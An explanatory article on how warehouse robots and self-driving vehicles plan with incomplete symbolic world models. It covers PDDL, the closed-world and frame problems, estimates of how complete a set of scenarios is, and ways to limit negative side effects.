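# Robots and vehicles that plan with incomplete symbolic world models: unmodelled scenarios in warehouses and on roads

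## How a robot plans with a symbolic model of its world

A symbolic world model is an explicit description of a task environment in terms of named objects, conditions and actions. A planner is a program that searches this description for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Researchers have used this approach to plan for robots since about 1970. It is still used in the software that coordinates warehouse fleets and, combined with neural networks, in self-driving vehicles. Engineers can read a symbolic model, check it and prove properties of the plans it produces. But the planner can use only what the model contains. If the designers left out spills on the floor, no plan will include steering around one, and the robot has to rely on another part of the system to deal with it.

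The pattern goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver for robots from the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a world model as a set of logical statements about where the robot is, where the objects are and what they are like. They gave each action a precondition, which must be true before the robot can take the action, and effects, which are statements to add to the model and statements to delete from it.

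The standard notation today is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee designed for a planning competition in 1998. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, wanted it to express the "physics" of a domain and include no advice on how to search. A PDDL task has two files. The domain file defines the actions and the predicates, which are properties that can be true or false. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. *An Introduction to PDDL*, by Helmert, defines the objects as things "in the world that interest us", so somebody has to decide beforehand which things to include.

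### Fetching a shelf

On Amazon's storage floors a robot docks under a shelf of stock, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where the items for customers' orders come off it. Cut down to the minimum, the job needs one robot (`r1`), one shelf (`s7`) and four locations: a charger, an aisle, the bay where the shelf stands, and the picking station. The aisle touches the other three, and there is no way round it. Two actions are enough:

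```
(:action move
  :parameters (?r - robot ?from ?to - location)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?from) (connected ?from ?to)
                     (not (blocked ?to)))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?r ?to) (not (robot-at ?r ?from))))

(:action pick
  :parameters (?r - robot ?s - shelf ?l - location)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (shelf-at ?s ?l) (empty ?r))
  :effect (and (carrying ?r ?s)
               (not (shelf-at ?s ?l)) (not (empty ?r))))
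```

The words with question marks are variables, which the planner fills with objects. The predicate `blocked` is there so that a supervisor can close a location for repairs. The `pick` action has nearly the same form as one that Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, wrote for a household robot. The problem file adds the starting facts and the goal:

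```
(:init (robot-at r1 charger) (shelf-at s7 bay) (empty r1)
       (connected charger aisle) (connected aisle charger)
       (connected aisle bay)     (connected bay aisle)
       (connected aisle station) (connected station aisle))
(:goal (and (robot-at r1 station) (carrying r1 s7)))
```

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. A model's state features are the properties that distinguish one state from another. Here they are the robot's position, the shelf's position, whether the robot has a load, and any closures. From the start, the robot can reach four positions with the shelf in the bay and the same four with the shelf on the robot's back, so a planner could try all eight states.

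That takes much more computation on a bigger floor, and Nilsson and Fikes proposed working from the difference between the present state and the goal. The goal requires `carrying`. Only `pick` adds that fact, and `pick` requires the robot to be in the bay, so getting to the bay becomes a subgoal. Both methods produce a five-step plan. The table leaves out the `connected` facts, which never change.

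| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | `robot-at r1 charger`, `shelf-at s7 bay`, `empty r1` |
| `move r1 charger aisle` | `robot-at r1 aisle`, `shelf-at s7 bay`, `empty r1` |
| `move r1 aisle bay` | `robot-at r1 bay`, `shelf-at s7 bay`, `empty r1` |
| `pick r1 s7 bay` | `robot-at r1 bay`, `carrying r1 s7` |
| `move r1 bay aisle` | `robot-at r1 aisle`, `carrying r1 s7` |
| `move r1 aisle station` | `robot-at r1 station`, `carrying r1 s7` |

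The fact `carrying r1 s7` survives the last two moves although `move` never mentions it. An earlier system needed a separate axiom for every relation that an action leaves unchanged, such as one stating that objects stay put when the robot drives. Nilsson and Fikes removed the need for these axioms by assuming that any relation an action does not name stays the same. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means that if a jolt in the aisle throws the shelf off the robot, the planner's state still contains `carrying r1 s7`. The robot has not yet carried out any of the steps in the table. Nilsson and Fikes distinguished applying an operator to the model, which is planning, from running the routine that turns the wheels.

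### The fallen box

Suppose that a carton slides off a neighbouring shelf into the aisle, and nobody adds `(blocked aisle)` to the problem file. The action `move` requires that the aisle not be blocked. In PDDL, any predicate that the initial state does not list as true is false by default. The planner therefore treats the aisle as free and returns the same five steps as before, which would take the robot into the carton.

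This default is the closed-world assumption, the rule that any fact the model does not state to be true is false. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, introduced it with an airline's list of flights. If the list has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a reader concludes that the flight does not make that trip. The rule keeps the model short, since false facts usually far outnumber true ones and need not be listed. Even in the tiny shelf example, the predicates and objects combine into 30 possible facts, of which nine are true at the start. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* describes the closed-world rule and the rule that unmentioned facts persist as, in a sense, duals. The closed-world rule yields a negative fact when the positive fact cannot be derived, and the persistence rule yields a positive fact when its negation cannot be derived.

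Reiter wrote that the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain", a condition he thought most applications met. A flight list more or less meets it, because the airline decides which flights exist and then writes them down. But a carton can fall in a warehouse without anyone recording it in the robot's problem file.

By default, PDDL treats an unlisted fact as false, but its `:open-world` option treats it as unknown. With this option on, a strict planner could not establish that any location was free, so the robot would stay at its charger until someone confirmed that the aisle was clear. A better remedy is a camera that detects the carton and adds the fact `(blocked aisle)`. The planner then finds no plan, because every route runs through the aisle.

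A warehouse worker would push the carton aside, but the planner cannot consider this because its model contains no carton. The model assumes domain closure, which Reiter (1981) described in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* as the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. The camera has supplied a fact about the aisle, but no object, no predicate for "light enough to push" and no action for pushing.

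An unmodelled scenario is a situation whose relevant objects, conditions, events or action effects the model cannot express or predict. The carton fits this definition in several ways. One is that the model cannot predict its fall, because no action has `blocked` among its effects and so no sequence of actions ever closes the aisle. Xiao and colleagues formalise the general case using two models. The robot plans with a model made up of states, predicates, actions and a transition function. A fuller model, which the robot does not have, governs the real environment and may contain further objects, predicates and effects, so a plan that is correct in the robot's model can still fail in the fuller one.

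### Chance that the model can represent

The shelf example leaves out actions that fail, for instance because the robot's wheels slip. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard way to account for such failures. It consists of states, actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each such step. Solving the MDP produces a policy, which assigns an action to every state so as to maximise the expected total reward. If the move from the aisle to the station fails one time in ten and leaves the robot in the aisle, T assigns a probability of 0.9 to the station and 0.1 to the aisle. The best policy is to repeat the move until it works, which takes about 1.1 attempts on average.

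An MDP takes for granted that the robot can tell which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops this. Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, in *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, define it by adding a set of observations and a function O that gives the probability of each one. The robot keeps a belief b, which is a probability for every state, and after taking action a and observing ω it computes a new one:

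b′(s′) = η · O(a, s′, ω) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The factor η makes the new probabilities add up to one. For example, a robot is certain that it is in the aisle, tries to move to the station, and then reads a floor marker with a sensor that is right 95% of the time. If the sensor reports "aisle", the station gets 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and the aisle gets 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. After rescaling, the probability that the robot is still in the aisle is 68%, so a second attempt is sensible.

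If the carton is in front of the wheels, the robot pushes against it and the sensor repeatedly reports "aisle". The only explanation the model allows is that the wheels slipped each time. Ten slips in a row have a probability of one in ten billion under this model. Yet T depends only on the current state and action, so the eleventh attempt has the same 0.9 chance of success as the first, and the policy is still to try. A separate program that counted the failures might detect the problem, but the MDP has no place to record them. The model assigns a probability to a slip but none to the carton, because no state contains it.

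Where this line falls depends on the model. A designer who thinks of jams can add a `jammed` state, give it a probability of 1% and plan for it like any other mishap. But the list of possible mishaps has no natural end, a difficulty logicians call the qualification problem. Ghallab and colleagues, who had met this problem in practice, gave the planning language PDDL a marking for actions whose preconditions the designer does not fully know. A planner may use these actions only as part of some larger action. Svegliato and colleagues observe that an unanticipated scenario is outside the decision-making model by definition, so the model lacks the information needed to resolve it.

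### Explicit models in warehouses and vehicles

Fleet software can have this structure without using PDDL. *Late Autumn* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study with the warehouse-automation company Symbotic, modelled the floor of an existing warehouse as a grid with 691 free cells and ran 100 simulated robots on it. The planner matches robots to pickups and deliveries, then searches for paths. Its rules for a valid plan act as preconditions: every robot must wait or move to a neighbouring free cell, no two robots may share a cell or swap places, and a robot can collect a load only by standing at the pickup cell for four time steps while it has room for the load.

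The simulator checks every joint move against the collision rules, so a bad change to the planner can slow the simulated fleet but cannot make two robots collide. The rules cover only robots and the fixed layout. Of the 691 free cells, 470 lie in corridors one robot wide, where a robot at work holds up the robots behind it. A carton in one of these corridors would also hold up robots, but it would not appear in the plan.

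Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) applies neural networks to a similar description. It represents the floor as a graph of locations and each robot by its position, heading, goal and whether it has a load. The networks learn from records of real fleets to forecast how the robots will move. In two of the four designs, the network predicts only each robot's next action, and a fixed rule then determines the resulting state, much as a PDDL effect would. When forecasting 60 seconds ahead on seven floors absent from its training data, the best design was off by about 8.7 metres on average.

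Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* says the system increases efficiency by 10% and already helps assign tasks, though the article also calls producing assignments a longer-term goal. It describes a grid in which a cell can hold an obstacle. The grid could therefore represent a fallen carton as an obstacle, but it would not include what the carton is or whether a robot could nudge it.

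In driving, the simplest explicit model is the route planner. Svegliato and colleagues built one for a prototype vehicle, with intersections as states, road segments as actions and lengths as costs. It assumes that there are no obstacles. Limiting a vehicle to certain roads, weather and speeds (its operational design domain) makes assumptions like this hold more often. A separate model covers obstacles. Its 40 states combine the vehicle's progress past the obstacle, whether the left and right lanes are open, and whether the obstacle is still in the way. Its five actions are stop, edge forward, go, pass, and pass with caution.

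Commercial vehicles are harder to classify. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large neural network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Most information passes between the network's components as learned vectors that engineers cannot read. The network also produces explicit objects, attributes and elements of a road graph, which the company uses to check the car's decisions as it drives.

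Waymo illustrates why it wants both with the example of a vehicle burning on the road ahead. The lanes may be physically clear, so a map of free space would let the car drive past. A vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, can identify the fire and prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the car treats its detailed map as one more input alongside its sensors, and that a separate layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer AI-based too, and the post doesn't explain how it encodes traffic laws, so it may not be the symbolic rule checker it sounds like. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single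 end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into driving, introduces risks.

Other developers have taken the opposite approach. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla scrapped an explicit, modular design for an end-to-end one, and the British company Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the modular design had been much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Accident reports on hybrid vehicles are hard to interpret because a mistake may come from an outdated map, a missing object class, a learned detector or a learned trajectory generator, and the car's behaviour seen from the street does not show which.

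## Why a complete model cannot be written

A team cannot make a world model complete by continuing to add to it, even if individual gaps are easy to repair. Anyone who has seen the fallen carton can fix the shelf model by adding a new type of object, a couple of predicates and a `push` action. The arguments against completeness come from logic, computation and statistics. The logical argument shows why nobody can certify that a list of conditions is complete. The computational argument explains why designers leave out things they already know about, and the statistical argument gives an estimate of how often something new will turn up.

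### Preconditions without end

Besides the three preconditions of `move`, a real robot needs charge in its battery, wheels that grip and a floor that will bear its weight. McCarthy's *Circumscription* illustrates this qualification problem with a traveller crossing a river by rowboat, who needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Each extra condition makes the rule harder to apply, and McCarthy notes that "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements".

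A description can also leave out ways of succeeding. McCarthy imagined giving someone the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The solver suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. On hearing the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak. The bridge is an omitted option, like pushing the carton aside, while the leak is an omitted obstacle, like the carton itself.

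People deal with this by assuming that things are normal until they learn otherwise. Ordinary logic cannot do the same, because it is monotonic: whatever follows from a set of facts still follows after someone adds more facts. McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a rule for jumping to the conclusion that the only things with a certain property are those that the known facts force to have it. For a predicate P and a set of facts A(P), the rule adds every statement of the form

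A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Here Φ is any candidate for a smaller version of P. If Φ satisfies all the facts about P, and everything in Φ is also in P, then P contains nothing beyond Φ.

In the warehouse, let P(x) mean that x prevents the robot from entering the aisle. A closure prevents entry if a supervisor has ordered one, and another robot prevents entry if it is standing there. At the moment there is neither. An empty Φ satisfies these facts, so P is empty too and the robot can plan to drive through. If someone then adds that a carton is lying in the aisle and that cartons prevent entry, an empty Φ no longer satisfies the facts, and it no longer follows that P is empty. The rule for `move` does not need to change, and can stay as short as "a robot that moves to a location arrives there unless something prevents it".

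That improves on an ever-longer list of preconditions, but if the carton falls and nobody adds the new sentences, circumscription still implies that the aisle is clear. McCarthy wrote that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. He considered circumscription a rule of inference in puzzles but "a rule of conjecture" in life. His language can express an unnamed obstacle, such as something besides a leak being wrong with the boat, but that is not enough for a planner to choose a response. He also doubted that probabilities would help, because someone has to think of a bridge or a sea monster as a possibility before assigning it a probability.

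### What an action changes and what it leaves alone

An action's effects, like its preconditions, are hard to write out in full. The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged property. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. One rule gives the object's colour after painting, and another gives its position after moving. Together they do not imply that the object in the garden is blue, because neither rules out that moving it changes its colour. Ruling out all such changes takes a separate axiom for almost every pair of action and property. The shelf model has two actions and six predicates, and it would need an axiom for each of the eight pairs, out of 12, in which the action leaves the predicate unchanged. A model with 100 actions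 and 1,000 properties would need close to 100,000 such axioms.

STRIPS avoided them with its persistence rule, but logicians needed longer to make such a rule work in formal logic. In their best-known obstacle, the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A naive rule that minimizes changes allows both the expected story, in which the victim dies, and one in which the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait. Later formalisms exclude the second story, and the encyclopedia describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved".

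The solution still depends on a good choice of predicates. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this with the "fridgeon", his term for any particle at a time when his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge on or off then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. A predicate such as `nearest-to-station` could cause a milder version of this problem in a warehouse model, since one robot's move can make it false of another robot that hasn't moved.

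Persistence also gives wrong answers whenever an action has indirect effects. Representing these effects is the ramification problem. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and the spoon in the cup moves with it. The shelf model has the same weakness if a designer adds a mug on shelf `s7` with the fact `(item-at mug bay)`. When the robot carries the shelf to the station, the model still places the mug in the bay, because no action updates the mug's location. A rule that items travel with their shelf would fix this. But a bottle on the shelf may also drip along the route, and a heavy load may drain the battery faster, and each of these effects needs its own rule.

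A designer could, with luck, list every condition that will ever matter in one particular warehouse, so these arguments don't prove that every model has a gap. But nobody could confirm that the list was complete by studying the model, because the closed-world and persistence rules produce a definite answer even where an entry is missing.

### Known facts that make the model too large

Designers also leave out things they know about, because including them would make planning too slow. Svegliato and colleagues, whose prototype car switches between separate small models, calculated the size of a single combined model. It would need a state for every combination of intersection and obstacle states, so with 30 intersections and three types of obstacle that each have 40 states, it would have 30 × 40³ = 1.92 million states.

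| Types of obstacle | States in one combined model | States in separate models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 70 |
| 2 | 48,000 | 110 |
| 3 | 1,920,000 | 150 |
| 4 | 76,800,000 | 190 |
| 5 | 3,072,000,000 | 230 |
| 6 | 122,880,000,000 | 270 |

Planning with the combined model is harder than its number of states suggests. In this POMDP, a full table of transition probabilities for one action would have 1.92 million squared, or about 3.7 trillion, entries. Svegliato and colleagues judged the model to be beyond the best solvers available to them. Their separate models are much smaller, but they do not describe obstacles that affect each other, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a garbage truck. The team left these interactions to future work.

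A planner can sometimes handle a huge number of states. The simulated Symbotic warehouse, with 100 robots on 691 free cells, has more than 10²⁸⁰ possible arrangements of robots, but its planner searches for paths and never has to list the arrangements. PDDL can also describe an enormous set of states in a few lines. Large numbers of states cause the most difficulty when a planner has to weigh uncertain outcomes across all of them, as a POMDP solver does. Better algorithms and faster computers keep increasing the number of states these solvers can handle, but coverage grows slowly. A solver that could handle 40 times as many states could include one more type of obstacle.

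The computational argument proves that some trade-off is necessary at any given time, but not that any particular fact has to be left out. A designer who knows which facts matter most can use the available states to represent those.

### Situations that have not come up yet

Even with unlimited computing power, designers who wanted to collect every type of situation from records of real traffic would find that the number of types depends on how they describe a situation. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), a method for analysing test drives, sorts stretches of driving by which features are present, such as oncoming traffic or pedestrians at a left turn. With n independent features there are 2ⁿ classes, so three features give eight classes and twenty give more than a million. The method uses trees of features to remove impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a road with a single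 lane.

The coupon-collector problem gives a first estimate of how many records the designers would need. Imagine 1,000 types of situation, all equally likely. When a collector has already seen k of them, the next record has a chance of (1,000 − k)/1,000 of being new, so the average wait for a new type is 1,000/(1,000 − k) records. Adding up these waits from k = 0 to k = 999 gives

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 records

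The first 500 types take about 693 records. The last ten take about 2,929, including an average of 1,000 for the final type. A team that judged its progress by the early discoveries would badly underestimate how many more records it needs.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, give a rule for when to stop collecting driving scenarios. They take the known scenario types with their frequencies, add one hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen probability, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared. They treat the list as complete if the real database is larger than the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the simulations and no new type has turned up. The number of draws required is at least about three divided by the probability of the hypothetical type, because that many draws reduce the chance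 of missing it to 5%.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second clips of a car and up to eight neighbours into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table compares the results with those for one of the invented motorway distributions that Hauer and colleagues used. The last three columns give the number of samples needed for 95% confidence at three frequencies of the hypothetical new type.

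| Data | Known types | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Recorded | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Recorded | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| Recorded | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The network's training set had 9,841 clips. For a new type with a frequency of one in 1,000, that is enough with 64 categories but far too few with 128. The traffic is the same in both cases, so whether the data count as complete depends on how finely the researchers divided it. The figure of 29,986 is about three times the number of clips, as one would expect if the rarest of the 128 categories had appeared only once. Roßberg and colleagues ran fewer simulations than the method calls for, so their numbers are approximate. They also balanced the clips so that staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right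 were about equally common, so the frequencies differ from those of ordinary traffic.

A second estimate uses the types that have appeared only once. The missing mass is the total probability of all types absent from the sample, or the chance that the next record belongs to a new type. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), work on estimating it goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their estimator is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of records. If a fleet has logged 10,000 situations and 40 types occur once each, the chance that the next situation is new is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. At 1,000 situations a day, the fleet would meet about four new types the next day.

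Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why this works. If we remove each record in turn, its type is missing from the remaining 9,999 only when that type occurred once, so the removed record's type appears new in 40 of the 10,000 cases. The estimate applies to the near future. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes a related estimator for the number of new types in a further batch of records, which performs well until the sample has doubled in size and can become unstable after that.

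### Why unequal frequencies make it harder

Real situations are not equally likely. In the example with 1,000 equally likely types, a collector who has drawn 7,485 records has about a 0.06% chance that the next one is of a new type. Suppose instead that familiar situations make up 99% of the traffic on a road, and 10,000 oddities, each with a probability of one in a million, make up the other 1%. After 300,000 records, the collector has seen about 2,600 of the oddities, and the chance that the next record is of a new type is still about 0.74%, some 13 times as high as in the first example despite 40 times as much data.

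A survey of road events cannot show how many rare types it has missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they count microbial species. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) shows that the number of very rare species can grow by several orders of magnitude without changing the sample, as long as their combined abundance stays the same. A road survey can therefore estimate how often something new will happen, but not how many entries a complete model would need. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes what this means for developers who find hazardous situations, fix them and look for more. If many rare types of failure-triggering event together have a substantial probability (a heavy tail), finding enough of them may cost more than any developer could afford.

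More detailed descriptions make the gap larger still. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied Good-Turing methods to data from wearable motion sensors. Describing each moment by the wearer's activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The share of the data in thinly sampled states rose as well. With a much finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples, and data from 275 hospital admissions gave the same percentage. The figure is this high largely because small samples were divided very finely, and it doesn't transfer to roads. But finer descriptions thin out road data too, since splitting a category can only leave fewer examples in each part.

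All these estimates count types within a vocabulary that somebody has already chosen. Roßberg and colleagues point out that methods based on predefined tags cannot detect scenarios outside those tags. Their own clips contain only the positions and speeds of vehicles, and the network assigns every clip to the nearest existing category. A mattress on the road would show up only in the way cars swerved around it. The estimates also assume that the records are independent draws from the traffic the vehicle will later meet. Hauer and colleagues warn against collecting all the data on one straight ten-kilometre stretch of motorway, and note that a new object alone, such as a kangaroo, can challenge a driving system. So while types seen only once remain common in the records, more new types will probably appear, but the estimates don't show whether those types will do any harm.

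### Modelling only what matters

A robot only needs to model what affects its task, and most facts about the world do not. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car has to slow down for people who want to cross, whatever the colour of their shirts. The number of people matters only if the car is choosing between waiting and taking a detour. Rakow defines a combination of observations and knowledge as relevant if the system cannot drop any part of it and still do equally well. An algorithm can then search for such combinations.

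This objection answers much of the computational and statistical arguments. Each independent yes-or-no feature that a designer can safely drop halves the number of classes, so the records cover a larger share of them. The objection is strongest where someone controls what can happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that classical AI owes its successes to narrow domains such as chess, where the set of possibly relevant facts is fixed and known in advance. A fenced storage floor with standard shelves is much closer to such a domain than a city street is.

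But Rakow's method starts from a model of the world, and somebody has to decide at design time which objects and relations the car can have beliefs about. Designers can use the algorithm to show that the car may ignore a fact in that model, but not to find facts the model lacks, and Rakow accepts that no world model will match reality. Even shirt colour becomes relevant once the designers think of road workers, because an orange vest helps to distinguish a person directing traffic from someone waiting to cross.

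Relevance also changes with the task. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard needs to know that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, but that it has exposed a patch of shelf if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising each context would themselves need a wider context, and so on without end. Fodor went further and held that anything might turn out to be relevant. One reply is that people overlook consequences too and still manage. That is a fair reply for an engineer, since a robot can be useful without being infallible, but the engineer must still decide which consequences to leave out of the model, with no guarantee that the choice is right.

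Developers sometimes discover what a model is missing only after deployment. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia. The paper also describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street and stayed there because the birds did not move. The cars avoided obstacles as the designers had intended, but their model did not include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds into leaving. The developers added this later.

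## How missing knowledge turns a correct plan into a harmful one

A plan is valid in a model if each action's preconditions hold when the action is due and the goal holds at the end. When the model has a gap, a robot following a valid plan may never reach its goal because an action fails, or it may reach the goal but cause damage on the way. A failed action is usually noticed because a sensor reading contradicts the model's prediction, but damage can go unnoticed because everything the model predicted still happens.

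### What can be missing

Suppose the `pick` action in the shelf example has no precondition about weight, and someone has overloaded shelf `s7`. The robot docks, the lift motor stalls and the shelf stays on the floor. The model predicted `carrying r1 s7`, so a load sensor exposes the missing precondition at once. A robot without such a sensor would drive to the station without the shelf and record the job as done. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) assumes for simplicity that an action whose real preconditions are false leaves the world unchanged, but a real shelf might tip over while being lifted.

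A missing effect tends to be discovered later, if at all. If the model leaves out the extra battery charge that a heavy shelf uses, every step works until the robot stops in the aisle with a flat battery. The robot can detect that it has stopped, but the action that the model described wrongly happened several steps earlier. In the case of the dripping bottle, no later step depends on a dry floor, so the robot delivers the shelf and meets its goal without detecting the spill, and the next robot skids on the wet floor.

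A robot whose model lacks a state feature treats situations that differ only in that feature as the same. Sharma and colleagues describe a robot that hands 3D-printed parts to a worker. A part fresh from the printer is hot, so the right plan is to apply coolant and then deliver it. If the robot's model omits temperature, hot and cold parts are in the same state, and its best plan is to deliver the part immediately. The model predicts nothing about heat, so a burnt hand doesn't contradict it. If the worker demonstrates the proper procedure, applying coolant seems unnecessary under the robot's model.

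Sharma and colleagues give a second example in a later version of the paper, in which a robot packs items into boxes. Its `stack` action lacks the condition that the item underneath must not be fragile. For two items, one of them glass, the robot finds a plan with five actions that puts the second item on top of the glass. A person who knows about the glass opens another box and needs six. The robot's plan is shorter for a general reason. Removing a feature from a model removes it from the preconditions too, which only makes goals easier to reach, so the best plan in the incomplete model never costs more than the best plan in the complete one. A manager who compared the two by speed would prefer the robot that breaks things. (The paper's remedy is to infer the missing condition from the demonstrations.)

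A missing object class causes a different problem. The sensors may well detect the object, but the software has to ignore it or fit it into an existing class. For example, a worker might kneel in an aisle to pick up a dropped label in a warehouse where the fleet software has classes only for shelves and robots. If the software classifies the worker as a stationary shelf, the robots plan a route around the worker. If it classifies the worker as another robot, they plan for the worker to move away along an assigned path. They can correct the mistake when the worker doesn't move as predicted, provided they are still far enough away to stop.

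The last kind of gap is an outside event, a change the robot doesn't cause, such as the falling carton. A worker might also wheel shelf `s7` away for repair while the robot is on its way to the bay. The model would still contain `(shelf-at s7 bay)`, but the robot would discover the change on arrival if it looked for the shelf before lifting. A carton that falls just after the robot has passed may not affect its plan but can block the robot that follows.

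These kinds overlap. The packing robot's model lacks both a feature, fragility, and a precondition that uses it. The distinction between the two matters when someone repairs the model. If the model already records weights, a designer can add the weight limit to `pick` in one line, but they must add a way to represent fragility before they can write a precondition about it.

### The box and the rug

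*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the example of a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Suppose the goal is eight squares away in a straight line, and each push moves the box one square and takes one unit of time. A rug covers four squares of this line and extends one square to either side of it. To avoid the rug, the robot has to push the box two squares sideways, eight forward and two back to the line, which takes 12 units.

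The model contains the robot's location and whether it is pushing the box, but not the type of surface, so the robot plans as if rug and bare floor were the same. The straight route scores 8 and the detour scores 12, where lower is better. The robot takes the straight route, which is optimal in its model, and leaves a dirty track across the rug.

Suppose the designer adds the surface to the state, along with a penalty of 5 for every push on the rug. The four pushes add 20, so the straight route costs 28 while the detour still costs 12, and the robot takes the detour. Any penalty above 1 per push would have the same result. At 0.5 per push, the straight route would cost only 10 and the robot would still dirty the rug, so the designer has to decide how much time a clean rug is worth.

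Penalizing damage can make matters worse if the model lacks the feature that explains it. Suppose a person reports the damage after each push along the straight route, but the learning program receives only the fact that the robot was pushing. Half the pushes earned a penalty of 5 and half earned none, so the program's best estimate is 2.5 per push, wherever the box is. The predicted penalty is then 20 for the straight route and 30 for the detour. The straight route's advantage grows from 4 units to 14, although all the feedback was accurate.

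### Limiting side effects with slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues call this kind of damage a negative side effect, meaning an action's undesired result that the agent's model or objective leaves out. Their taxonomy sorts side effects by seven properties. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* likewise defines side effects by what changes in the real world, since an inaccurate model can fail to predict those changes.

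| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car that splashes through a puddle; a car that misses a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | A mark on a wall; a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A puddle on one road; puddles on every road to the destination |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A dirtied rug in a home full of rugs; the same in a home with one |
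| Stochasticity | Certain or probabilistic | A box that always dirties the rug; a robot that scratches the wall in a fifth of its slips |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A scratch in view of the camera; dirt that no sensor registers |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A car stuck behind seagulls; a car that arrives on time after soaking someone |

Better sensors alone would not solve the problem, because a robot may detect the scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that people mind scratches. Designers also have trouble anticipating damage that does not interfere with the task, because their tests mostly check whether the robot completes it.

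The group proposed a method for such cases in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) and expanded it in the 2022 paper. The robot first collects feedback about which actions do damage. A learning program then generalises from this feedback to situations the robot has not tried, and the robot plans again with the learned penalty. The planner optimises the task first, then reduces the penalty as far as it can without giving up more than a fixed amount of task performance, called the slack and written δ. It keeps the penalty separate from the travel time because the two may have different units, such as minutes and the price of cleaning a rug, and a weighted sum needs careful tuning.

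A user can choose the slack, or an algorithm can calculate the smallest one that avoids all the damage. The algorithm solves the task once with every action available and once with the damaging actions disabled, and takes the difference:

δ = |V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)|

Here V(s₀) is the best expected reward from the starting state s₀, and V̂(s₀) is the best expected reward without the damaging actions. For the rug, the slack is |−8 − (−12)| = 4. If every plan needs a damaging action, the algorithm returns infinity and the user has to set a limit. A user who allowed a slack of only 2 for the rug would get no benefit, because every route of ten steps or fewer crosses its full length.

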